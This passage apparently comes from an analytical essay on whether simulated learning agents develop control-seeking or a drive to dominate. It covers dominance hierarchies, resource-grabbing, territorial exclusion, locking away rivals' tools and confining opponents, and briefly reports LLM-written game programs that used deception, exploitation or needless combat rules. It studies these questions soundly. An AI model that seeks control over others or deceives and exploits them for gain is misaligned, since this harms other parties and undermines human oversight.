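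DomWorld also reproduces some behaviour of real hens. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) compared 14 simulated groups of four with an earlier study of 14 groups of hens. In both, about 98 per cent of the completed hierarchies were free of circles (A over B, B over C and C over A), but the researchers had raised StepDom to 9 to get this match. They didn't adjust the model to fit how often one individual attacked the same rival several times in a row, so that comparison is a better test. Such series made up 52 per cent of fights in the model and 49 per cent among the hens. But the longest series was 17 attacks in the model and about 120 among the hens, and, unlike hens, simulated losers seldom retaliated at once.

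The agents in DomWorld have no reward to increase. They attack because they are programmed to, so the model cannot show that attacking emerges without being programmed or that it benefits the attacker. It does show how much social structure can follow once a designer builds in attacks and winner and loser effects.

### Learning rules set by evolution

*The Evolution of Social Dominance through Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by the zoologist Olof Leimar, replaced the handwritten attack rules with learning. Its agents adjust how aggressive they are towards each member of their group. Their genes determine how fast they learn, how aggressive they are at first and how much they generalise from one opponent to another. Evolution favoured agents that recognised individuals, learned from watching other agents fight and generalised only to a limited extent.

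Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, extended the model. In each round of a contest, two agents choose between an aggressive and a submissive action, and they fight if both are aggressive. Agent $i$'s preference for aggression towards agent $j$ is

$$f\,\theta_i + (1-f)\,\theta_{ij} + c\,\xi_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is what the agent has learned about opponents in general, $\theta_{ij}$ is what it has learned about this opponent, and $\xi_{ij}$ is its imprecise impression of which of the two is stronger. $c$ determines how much that impression matters. The higher the total, the more likely the agent is to be aggressive.

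The number $f$ governs winner and loser effects by setting how much of what an individual learns from one opponent carries over to others. If $f$ is 0, nothing carries over, so beating one rival has no effect on the next contest with a stranger. If $f$ is 1, everything carries over, as in DomWorld, where a single score covers all rivals. Hemelrijk built full carryover into DomWorld, whereas Leimar and Bshary let $f$ evolve.

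Hierarchies formed in all 12 simulated situations, which differed in how much reproduction depended on rank and how heavily it favoured the top-ranked agents. Most pairs settled their dominance relationship in their first contest. Stronger agents usually ranked higher, with a correlation between strength and rank of 0.85 to 0.89 in most situations.

A dominance hierarchy requires agents to have a reason to submit as well as to attack, and in Leimar and Bshary's simulations the reason to submit was the harm that fighting caused. When they removed both the loss of strength and the risk of death, the agents never stopped fighting and no hierarchy formed. The hawk–dove game likewise predicts that everyone attacks when fighting does too little harm.

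Submission can be the better strategy for a weak agent. In some simulations, 80 per cent of reproduction didn't depend on rank, and the top-ranked agent got all of the rest. The lowest-ranked agents fought less than the top-ranked ones because their early losses made them quick to give up against everyone, but they still got their share of that 80 per cent. Strong loser effects of this kind evolved in these conditions, which suggests that selection can favour staying out of dominance struggles.

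#### When harming subordinates pays

In a related study, *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) let evolution determine how dominant agents treat subordinates. They added a genetic trait for interference, by which a dominant agent reduces the resources its subordinates have for reproduction but also loses some of its own.

They varied whether agents competed for reproduction mainly within their own group or with the whole population. If each group always produces the same number of offspring, an agent that prevents its neighbours from reproducing gets a larger share. If each agent's offspring depend only on its own resources, harming a neighbour brings almost no benefit. Without any harm from fighting to an agent's ability as a parent, the interference trait evolved as follows:

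| Competition for reproduction | Evolved strength of interference |
|---|---|
| With the whole population | 0.02 |
| Half and half | 0.80 |
| Within the group | 6.76 |

When the researchers made interference less effective and more harmful to the individual interfering, it evolved to nearly zero, even where competition was entirely within the group. They had built in the ability to harm subordinates, but individuals evolved to use it very little unless it benefited them on balance. This is further evidence that natural selection need not produce an impulse to dominate.

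#### An evolved reward for aggression

The same simulations also produced something closer to a drive. An agent's offspring arrive at the end of the season, too late for the agent to learn from them, so during the season it learns from a penalty for each fight and a reward for being aggressive. Its genes determine the size of this reward, which evolved to between 0.57 and 0.95 in the six situations in the second study.

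The penalty for a round of fighting is about 1 between equals. If one agent is stronger than the other by a typical amount, the penalty is about 0.6 for the stronger agent and 1.6 for the weaker one. A reward of 0.9 exceeds the stronger agent's penalty but not the weaker one's, so the stronger agent learns to fight and the weaker one learns to submit. Evolution thus produced a short-term reward that leads agents to compete for a long-term benefit.

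These agents, if moved to a world where rank brought no offspring, should still find aggression against yielding rivals rewarding. Leimar and Bshary didn't run that experiment, but the prediction follows from how their agents learn, and it fits the definition of a drive. The finding supports one part of Zador and LeCun's argument, that natural selection *can* instil a taste for dominance. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, found more generally that when learners compete for resources, including in hawk–dove games, they readily evolve biases in how they value their actions.

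However, the designers had included a gene for a reward tied to aggression. Where agents competed with the whole population, this reward also evolved to be lower when fighting damaged an agent's ability as a parent, falling from 0.82 to 0.57.

### Chicken Coop and its payoffs

The simplest of these models has no evolution, no differences in strength and no rules about winning. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their game, Chicken Coop, is based on Chicken, which has the same structure as hawk–dove. Six agents split into random pairs, and each plays either hawk or dove against its partner. Each agent observes only a number that identifies its opponent. Each also has its own neural network, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains to earn as much reward as possible.

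The payoffs to an agent are:

| | Rival plays hawk | Rival plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Play hawk** | −10 | 5 |
| **Play dove** | −2 | 0 |

If the rival attacks with probability $p$, playing hawk earns

$$-10p + 5(1-p) = 5-15p$$

on average, while playing dove earns $-2p$. The two are equal when $p = 5/13$, or about 38 per cent. If both agents attack that often, neither can do better by changing, but each averages −0.77 per meeting. They would be better off if neither ever attacked, since each would then get 0.

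An agent should yield if it knows its rival will attack, because losing 2 is better than losing 10, and attack if it knows its rival will yield, because gaining 5 is better than gaining 0. So once both agents in a pair know which is the hawk and which is the dove, neither has a reason to change. As in the hawk–dove game, players that adapt separately tend to move towards this split.

In Chicken Coop, a hawk and a dove earn 3 between them, while two doves earn 0 because they leave the resource untouched. In the earlier hawk–dove example, two doves shared the resource and so earned as much together as a hawk and a dove. Chicken Coop's payoffs therefore favour inequality both because an agent gains by attacking a rival that yields and because the pair then earns more than if neither had attacked.

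The gains are very uneven. If the six agents form a strict ranking and meet each other equally often, they average the following amounts per meeting:

| Rank | Rivals it dominates | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.0 |

The two lowest-ranked agents would be better off in a group where nobody attacked. But neither can bring that about alone, and an agent that attacks a known hawk loses 8 more than one that yields.

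### From pairs to a ranking

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents. They counted a pair as having a dominance relationship if one agent attacked the other more often than it was attacked, by more than 55 percentage points. The agents converged on stable relationships, and the 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies. Only 17 contained a circle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

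Circles were much rarer in Chicken Coop than they would be by chance. Six agents form 15 pairs, and each relationship can go either way, so there are $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible hierarchies. Only 720 of them, one for each way to put six agents in order, are free of circles. If a coin toss had settled every relationship, just 2.2 per cent of hierarchies would have been free of circles, compared with 93 per cent of the distinct hierarchies in Chicken Coop.

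The payoffs cannot explain this. Each relationship in a circle is as stable as one in a strict ranking, and the group earns just as much. Circles would even let the agents share the rewards more equally, since three could dominate three rivals each and the other three could dominate two. So something must have carried over from one relationship to another.

The most likely explanation is that the agents generalise. Each agent uses the same neural network against all five rivals, so training that makes it more aggressive towards one can make it more aggressive towards others. This would work like the winner effect that Hemelrijk programmed into DomWorld, although nobody programmed it into Chicken Coop. Other simulations fit this explanation. In *Winner-loser effects improve social network efficiency between competitors*, Hermanussen, Dammhahn and colleagues (2023) found that random contests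 between equals produced few trios with a consistent order when winning and losing had no effect on later contests. Rachum and colleagues didn't measure how much their agents generalised, so the explanation remains an inference.

Which agent ended up on top appears to have been arbitrary. If 300 populations each picked one of the 720 strict rankings at random, they would produce about 245 different ones on average, close to the 248 hierarchies that appeared. The agents did not differ in strength, so their identifying numbers served only to distinguish their roles, as order of arrival can among animals.

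Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with hens and mice, and found similar patterns. For example, in both simulated groups of 12 and real groups of 12 male mice, circles were least likely to include the top or bottom rank. But the researchers chose the learning rate that made the simulated groups most like the mice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two kinds of hierarchy have the same cause. In preliminary tests with higher learning rates, the hierarchies became unstable, and agents held one rank for a while and then moved to another.

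### Recognising rivals and training newcomers

To test whether the hierarchies depended on recognition, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of 11 levels of accuracy, from completely random to always correct. As agents identified their opponents less accurately, the differences in aggression within pairs shrank and the hierarchy disappeared. An agent in the middle of a ranking has to attack some rivals and yield to others, which it can't do if it doesn't know which one it is facing.

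In principle, some inequality could persist even if agents couldn't recognize one another. With the payoffs in Chicken Coop, a group of six such agents could settle into a pattern where two always attack and four always yield. The attackers would average 2 per meeting and the others −0.8, and no agent could do better by switching. But this would divide the group into two classes without ranking the agents within them, and the two attackers would fight every time they met. A visible sign of rank can replace recognition, as in the versions of DomWorld where agents see one another's scores.

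The researchers then tested whether a hierarchy could outlast most of its members. They grouped experienced agents from an established group with untrained newcomers, who took over the identifying numbers of the missing members. Two experienced agents were enough to pass much of the old order on to four newcomers. In the median case, 80 per cent of the relationships among the newcomers matched those between the agents they had replaced, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

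This can happen without any intention to teach. An experienced agent that used to attack number 4 will attack the new number 4 too. The newcomer learns to yield, and if it generalises, it also becomes more likely to yield to other newcomers. A newcomer that inherits a high rank finds that experienced agents yield to it, and learns to attack.

When both experienced agents treat two newcomers the same way, the experienced agents' behaviour does not indicate which newcomer ranks higher. If chance determines those relationships and the experienced agents' behaviour determines all the others, the median group of four newcomers would reproduce five of its six relationships, close to what Rachum and colleagues found.

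They describe the experienced agents as enforcing the hierarchy, since a newcomer that attacks a superior usually loses 10. The experienced agents don't need a motive to punish. Playing hawk brings more reward against any rival that attacks less than 38 per cent of the time, so an agent trained to maximise its reward will keep playing hawk against a rival that rarely attacks, and will therefore punish it when it does.

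### Rank without a drive for rank

No rule in Chicken Coop assigns ranks or rewards an agent for having a high one, so the ranking is unspecified behaviour. But the designers did make attacking one of two possible actions, and they gave an agent 5 points for attacking a rival that yields. They also deliberately chose a game with two stable outcomes for each pair, each favouring a different agent. Dominance relationships between pairs were therefore almost certain to emerge, and the real discovery was that these relationships formed a ranking.

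These agents learned individually, without natural selection, so they count against Boudry's claim that only blind selection produces control-seeking. The counterexample is weak because the game itself rewarded taking a resource from a rival. A stronger one would involve agents rewarded only for something other than taking from rivals, like those in the orchard.

The names of the actions also make the result sound more sinister than it is. Training would have gone the same way if the designers had called them "go first" and "wait", but the result would look like a convention about right of way. Rachum and colleagues themselves describe dominance hierarchies as a social convention that can help groups cooperate.

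If two agents in Chicken Coop took turns playing hawk, each would average 1.5 per meeting, as much as the average member of a hierarchy. Agents that remembered which of them attacked last time might have found this fairer convention, but these agents observe only who their opponent is, so they can't alternate.

In *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, Franz, van der Post and colleagues (2011) gave their agents that ability. A genetic trait determined how winning changed an agent's willingness to fight the same rival again. If winning made it more willing, stable dominance relationships formed. If winning made it much less willing, the two agents took turns. When the resource was valuable, only stable dominance evolved. When it was worth little, either pattern could evolve, depending on the population's initial state.

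Turn-takers did better among themselves because they rarely fought, but they lost out to rivals that tried to establish dominance. Once common, either strategy could therefore keep the other from spreading. Dominance is one of several ways to avoid constant fighting, and whether it appears depends on the stakes, what agents can remember and how their rivals already behave.

It is unknown whether Chicken Coop's agents would still seek dominance if it no longer increased their reward. One could test this by changing the payoffs after training so that two doves received 6 each. An agent facing a rival that yields would then get 6 for yielding too and only 5 for attacking. If it still attacked after trying both and having ample time to learn, that would be evidence of a drive to dominate. Rachum and colleagues didn't run this test, and their results can be explained without such a drive, because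 high rank always brought more reward than low rank.

The agents also couldn't leave, look for another resource or work on a shared task, so every decision was about whether to attack or yield. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding common goals, as well as disadvantages to high rank that might outweigh its benefits.

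## Reinforcement-learning agents that compete for resources

Chicken Coop's agents got points for attacking a rival that yielded, and they couldn't avoid each other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, ran an experiment with neither drawback, using a game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017).

### Gathering

Two agents move around a grid where apples grow. An agent gets one point for each apple it picks, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" an agent, which then leaves the game for a while. Tagging itself doesn't change either agent's score, so its only use is to keep a rival away from the apples.

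Each agent learned separately, with its own small neural network, and treated the other as part of its surroundings. It saw the nearby part of the grid and chose among eight actions, such as stepping left, turning or firing. The agents were trained with deep Q-learning, in which the network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. They acted at random at first, then relied increasingly on these estimates. Training ran for 40 million steps, in games of 1,000 steps each.

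Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents that trained with scarce apples or long time-outs fired more often than those that trained with plentiful apples or short time-outs. The differences appeared early and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

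An example with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose that an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and that tagging a rival takes ten steps of chasing and aiming. If one apple appears every ten steps and the agents share them equally, each picks one every 20 steps, so an agent gives up half an apple to tag its rival. The tagger then picks twice as many apples while the rival is away, and so gains 1.25 extra apples if the time-out lasts 25 steps but only 0.25 if it lasts five. If an apple appears at every step, both agents can already pick at their maximum rate, so tagging gains nothing however long the time-out.

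The experiment fits this reasoning. Agents with a higher discount factor tagged more, probably because the extra apples come only after the work of tagging. When apples were very plentiful, even these agents didn't learn to tag. (Whether an agent that has already learned to tag would stop once apples became plentiful is a separate question.)

Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones and recorded the rewards each received. Where individual and common interests conflicted, the result was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is better whatever the rival does, although both would do better if neither attacked. In the hawk–dove game, backing down can be the better choice because fights cause injuries, but tagging doesn't injure anyone. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while an agent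 that never fired had none. Gathering is therefore like a hawk–dove game in which injuries are minor, so everyone attacks because there is no reason to yield. It produces conflict but gives little reason to expect a stable dominance relationship.

### Larger networks and the Wolfpack game

In Wolfpack, a hunting game from the same paper, two agents, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The uncooperative strategy is to hunt alone. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could share it from farther away. Some wolves found each other first, then chased the prey together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

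Leibo and colleagues trained agents with two sizes of neural network in each game. Agents with larger networks tagged other players more often in Gathering and hunted alone less often in Wolfpack.

Their explanation is that the harder skill differed between the two games. An agent can pick apples while paying almost no attention to its rival, but it has to track a moving rival to hit it with a beam. A wolf can catch the prey while ignoring its partner, but a joint hunt takes coordination. In both games, the larger network made the harder strategy easier to learn.

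Larger networks made agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other. If network size is a crude measure of intelligence, this supports Zador and LeCun's argument that intelligence by itself doesn't generate a drive for domination. But it also counts against the stronger claim that intelligence and dominance are unrelated. A more capable agent may seek control more where control is useful and hard to achieve, so a weak agent may be peaceful only because it can't aim.

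The comparison covers only two sizes of network, and the standard one had just two layers of 32 units each. It also doesn't show whether real conflicts are more like Gathering or more like Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues mention a narrow corridor as a place where both kinds can occur, because standing aside to let a partner through takes coordination, and so does blocking a rival.

### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

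In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents pick. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied what happens when agents can destroy their own supply. In their commons game, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others are growing within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth at each step |
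|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

Agents get a reward only for collecting apples. If they strip an area bare, no apples grow there again until the next episode, which begins after 1,000 steps. Agents can also tag each other. A single hit removes the victim for 25 steps but has no direct effect on either agent's reward.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, in a way that was close to optimal. It had good reason to, since any apple it left would still be there for it later. When twelve agents learned together on a larger map, they went through three phases:

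1. **Peace and plenty.** At first the agents wandered at random and picked whatever apples they came across. Tagging brought them no benefit, and they soon learned not to do it.
2. **Exhaustion.** After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map. At the low point, the apples were gone by about halfway through an episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.
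3. **Conflict.** From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that they could tag a rival to get apples it would otherwise have taken. They did this first when apples were very scarce and later when there were more of them.

As the fighting spread, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level. Each tagged agent spent 25 steps away from the apples, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time and the apples could grow back. Perolat and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents that couldn't tag. Those agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

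The first phase is as informative as the third. The agents had a weapon from the beginning but learned not to use it while it brought no benefit. They began using it again only after their success at gathering had made apples scarce.

The agents' incentives explain the spread of tagging to times of greater abundance more simply than an emerging drive would. The researchers compared the returns of agents that did and didn't tag, in groups with different proportions of each. After 3,000 episodes, tagging was the better choice however many others tagged, so the only Nash equilibrium was for everyone to do it. But the group did best when seven members didn't tag. Individual agents therefore had an incentive to fight more than was good for the group, which explains their behaviour without assuming that they liked fighting.

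### Territories and entrances

Perolat and colleagues also tested whether an agent would learn to keep others out of part of the map. They thought it would need an advantage to do this, so they let only one of the twelve agents tag. That agent learned to stay in a smaller part of the map than the others and drive them off with its beam, and it collected more apples than they did. It harvested sustainably inside its territory, while the eleven unarmed agents mostly exhausted the apples elsewhere.

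This is close to the orchard example, in which an agent blocks a gap in a fence to keep the apples behind it for itself. The reward for apples was enough to make the armed agent hold land, with no reward for owning it, because an agent that can keep others out also benefits from any apples it leaves to grow. But the researchers had given it a monopoly on force, so the run shows what an agent may do with such an advantage, not how it would get one.

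In another experiment, all the agents could tag, but the researchers changed the walls. Three of the maps had the same apples in the same places:

| Map | Could agents easily keep others out? | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | Yes | Higher |
| Walled regions with extra entrances | Less easily | Lower |
| No walls | No | Lower |

On the map with single entrances, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time, although its lead eventually faded. On a fourth map, which also had single entrances but where apples grew faster in one region, the other agents never caught up. On the two more open maps, the agent that did best early in training had no lasting advantage.

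The three maps test the effect of defensibility, which the experiments with evolved robots and simulated animals did not. The agents had the same weapon and the same apples on all three maps, and the result supports the theory that defensibility matters. The evidence of exclusion is partly indirect because the researchers measured inequality in rewards.

This inequality isn't a dominance hierarchy. An agent in the commons game saw every rival as an identical red square, so it couldn't learn to attack one individual and yield to another. It could still guard an entrance, because keeping all rivals out doesn't require telling them apart.

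### Locking away what rivals need

Agents can also gain control by taking things they have no use for themselves. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI in which this happened. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The hiders could move for the first 40 per cent of each game while the seekers had to stay still.

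After that, the hiders got a point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Apart from a penalty for straying too far from the play area, this was the only reward, so the agents got nothing for moving or locking objects.

Over hundreds of millions of games, each team kept finding answers to the other's latest strategy:

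| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort |
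| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their fort |

Building a fort helps hiders directly by blocking the seekers' view, while locking away a ramp helps them only by preventing the seekers from using it. Hiders learned to keep ramps from seekers even in a simpler version of the game where the researchers gave agents no way to lock them. There, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

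The researchers rewarded winning, and one team's gain was always the other's loss, so anything that hindered the seekers helped the hiders. Because the rules made the teams opponents, their conflict doesn't show that agents tend to be hostile. However, the researchers did not reward seizing objects. The reward for staying out of sight led the hiders to take control of every ramp and box they could, including ones they didn't need.

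The agents did so only under certain conditions. When Baker and colleagues made the training worlds less varied, the agents developed fewer strategies. In a world without interior walls, for example, lone hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. When agents trained on much smaller batches of experience, the hiders never learned to lock away the ramps.

The hiders also gave up on control when it was too hard. In one variant, they could earn extra points by eating food while hidden. Whenever they ate a piece, another appeared somewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square, but when they were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

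### Agents that kept their distance

Competition for food can also drive agents apart. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) used a world modelled on massively multiplayer online role-playing games. Up to 128 agents at a time searched a map for food and water, and each got one point for every step it stayed alive. Water never ran out, but a patch of forest lost its food when an agent stepped on it and had a 2.5 per cent chance of recovering at each later step.

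Agents explored more of the map as their number rose, which the researchers attribute to the incentive to avoid competition. The researchers also divided agents into separate populations, each with its own neural network. A single population tended to follow one long route into the map, while eight populations spread out along many shorter routes and tended to settle in different regions.

In some runs, agents could also fight. A close-range strike did 10 points of damage, enough to kill an agent at full health, and weaker attacks worked from further away. Each point of damage transferred a unit of food and water from the victim to the attacker. Suarez and colleagues write that this "serves as an incentive to engage in combat". Attacks in Neural MMO are therefore weaker evidence of unspecified behaviour than tagging in Gathering, where an agent that tags its rival still has to collect the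 apples.

The agents learned to attack opportunistically from the edge of their range, which was sensible because an agent close enough to kill a rival is also close enough for the rival to strike first. Suarez and colleagues don't report how often agents attacked, and they say they made meeting other agents a disadvantage in the runs where they measured exploration. The spreading out therefore doesn't show that agents prefer peace, only that scarcity need not lead to conquest, since moving away from a rival can work better than fighting it.

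Later versions of the game are less useful for this question because they build in much more conflict. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes 16 teams that gather resources, pick up weapons and fight. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes adding reproduction and kinship. An agent would give a quarter of its health and resources to each offspring and benefit from the survival of others in proportion to the genes they share. Researchers could then test whether relatedness determines food sharing in learning agents, as Waibel and colleagues found it did in evolved robots.

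### Did the designers put the conflict there?

Gathering's designers gave the agents a beam and made apples scarce. A natural objection is that they in effect built in the conflict, and the agents only found it.

The experiments partly address this objection. Neither a weapon nor scarcity was enough on its own to cause fighting. Agents with the same beam seldom used it when apples were plentiful, and agents in the commons game at first learned not to use it at all. Agents in Gathering could share scarce apples if time-outs were short, and Neural MMO's agents could go elsewhere. The maps with different walls show that layout matters even when the weapon and the food supply are the same.

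In the version of the commons game without tagging, the game's weapon, agents still grabbed resources, and more destructively than agents that could tag. But they had no way to keep others from taking resources they hadn't yet picked.

Agents can sometimes learn to use objects against their opponents. Baker and colleagues tried a game in which three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. The seekers gained points for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost the same number. While the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to bring a box without blocking the others' way out. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

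The researchers write that this "was completely surprising to us". They hadn't supplied a beam, a rule for capture or a reward for confining anyone. The strategy also persisted when they changed the rules. When they removed a penalty for going near the outer walls, the hiders learned the strategy twice as fast, and one of them stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers away. But the researchers had made the two teams opponents and left the seekers helpless for half of each game.

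Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, ran a simpler experiment without opposing teams. They trained two agents to cross a grid to the opposite side. Each got a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision. Although their starting positions were symmetrical, one agent learned to go straight to its target while the other learned to wait or step aside. Whichever agent found the reward first became the one that went straight.

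These rewards have the same structure as the hawk–dove game. Going straight is best if the other agent gives way, and giving way is better than crashing. By Grewal and colleagues' definition, the two agents had a dominance relationship. The collision penalty functioned like an injury, and the space where their paths crossed was scarce, even though the agents had no weapons and nothing to collect. The result could also be interpreted as a traffic convention, as could the hierarchy in Chicken Coop.

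Designers sometimes hand-code the tendency to seek resources, which comes before any conflict over them. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) compares such hand-written rules with learned ones. In its simulations, cooperators learned individually to move towards richer neighbouring patches. They gathered in clusters as a result, which made those patches richer still and attracted more cooperators. When the researchers removed this preference from the learned rules, the cooperators no longer clustered. When defectors learned as fast as cooperators, the clusters were weaker, scoring 7.9 on the study's measure instead of 24.7. Resource-seeking can therefore emerge from learning, but here it brought cooperators together without giving any agent control over another.

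A control condition that removed every opportunity for conflict would reveal nothing about control-seeking, which can be observed only when agents can affect each other and some can gain at others' expense. The experiments show that designers don't need to specify attacks, territories or the seizure of objects. They only need to create a world in which such things are possible and help agents get what they are rewarded for.

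The experiments are much weaker evidence of how common such worlds are, because researchers choose what to build, as they do in experiments with evolved creatures. Suarez and colleagues adjusted their game over several rounds and answer the charge of "cherrypicking environment design" by saying that good design is the whole point.

The results count against Boudry's claim about blind selection, and more strongly than Chicken Coop does, because the designers of Gathering and the commons game rewarded agents only for apples. Boudry could reply that tagging is a narrow response to a particular situation, unlike an animal's lasting, general drives. The experiments don't contradict that, since the agents learned to seek control where it was useful and otherwise mostly left each other alone.

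### Policies that language models write

In recent work, a language model writes the agents' policies as computer programs, replacing millions of steps of trial and error. These models most likely learned from papers about these games, so their programs are poor evidence that control-seeking emerges unbidden. But the programs can show how the stated goal affects what agents do.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for thousands of strategies, half of them selfish and half good for the group. In one of their games, players share a stock that grows back, and each can take a restrained amount or twice as much. The stock never shrinks if everyone takes the restrained amount, but if everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, it is gone for good after one round.

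The researchers then simulated users who copy the model and attitude of more successful users. In groups of four, 56 per cent of users ended up with the cooperative attitude in this game, and the groups achieved 91 per cent of the possible welfare, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible outcome. In groups of 64, 19 per cent were cooperative and welfare fell to 15 per cent. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some of them consisted entirely of cooperators, whose success led others to copy them. The researchers had asked for the selfishness, but its spread was emergent, as was the resulting exhaustion, which was the kind Perolat and colleagues saw when their agents couldn't tag.

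Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let each program read its opponent's code from the previous round. In one game, the Coin Game, a player loses two points whenever its opponent takes a coin of the player's colour. The language model Kimi K2 wrote programs with one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped. The programs written with the deceptive goal attempted exploitation most often, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Those written only to maximise score mixed exploitation with defence, though the model had been neither told to exploit anyone nor forbidden to.

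*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) returned to Gathering, with ten agents and about 120 places where apples grow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a program and revised it three times, with feedback after each attempt. All ten agents ran the same program, and the goal was always to maximise the average reward per agent. In some runs, the feedback was only this average. In others, it also included measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

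In one of Gallego's examples, a model given only the average reward as feedback wrote code that divided the map into strips, one for each agent, but also included elaborate combat rules. An agent would fire at any rival it could knock out, chase wounded opponents up to eight squares away and run when one more hit would knock it out. With the additional measures, a model divided the map according to which agent could reach each square first, and no agent ever fired.

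These combat rules are unusual because they probably brought no benefit. In the 2017 version of Gathering, an agent that tagged its rival got more apples for itself. Here the goal was to raise the average for all ten agents, so one agent's gain didn't help if another lost as much. Apples also grew back on a fixed timer, so removing agents didn't protect the supply the way it had in the commons game. Gallego concludes that the combat wasted actions, though the waste must have been small. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 apples per step with only the average as feedback and 4.59 with the additional measures, while Claude's collected 3.47 and 3.53.

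The instructions are a more likely explanation for the combat than a taste for fighting in language models. They described the model as an expert in game theory, presented the game as a social dilemma and said that the beam removes "rivals". They also supplied ready-made functions for listing opponents and for taking an "exploitative action". A model trained on descriptions of Gathering could readily infer from this that playing well included combat. One of the additional measures hinted at the opposite, because it defined peace as the absence of aggressive beaming. Gallego gives examples from representative runs but does not report how many programs included combat. Repeating the experiment with neutral names for the beam and the other agents would show whether the models still wrote rules for chasing wounded opponents.

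## Whether control sought as a means becomes a goal in itself

In most of the experiments so far, agents that fought, hoarded or shut others out got more food, safety or offspring by doing so. Zador and LeCun could accept nearly all of those results, because they deny only a drive for domination. Such a drive would persist where dominating no longer brought any benefit.

If an agent seeks control only as a means, people can discourage it by making control useless or counterproductive, but an agent with a drive for control would keep seeking it anyway. It therefore matters whether control that starts as a means can become a goal, through either selection or training.

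### Why selection favours goals other than offspring

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring, but an animal can't easily learn from how many offspring it has. They arrive late and in small numbers, after thousands of decisions, so it's hard to tell which decisions helped. Food and victories give much faster feedback.

According to an analysis by Samuelson and Swinkels, quoted in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), an agent that fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants if it cared only about descendants, but an agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things, such as eating and sex. Rank could be another such thing, and Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals did evolve an inborn reward for aggression.

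An agent born with a preference for high rank learns from its reward, not from its fitness, so learning during its lifetime won't remove that preference even after high rank no longer helps it produce offspring.

David Ackley and Michael Littman built agents of this kind in 1991. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the model. Agents moved around a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and could reproduce once they had stored enough energy. The experimenters set no fitness function. Each agent inherited two neural networks:

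- An evaluation network judged how good the agent's situation was. It never changed during the agent's life.
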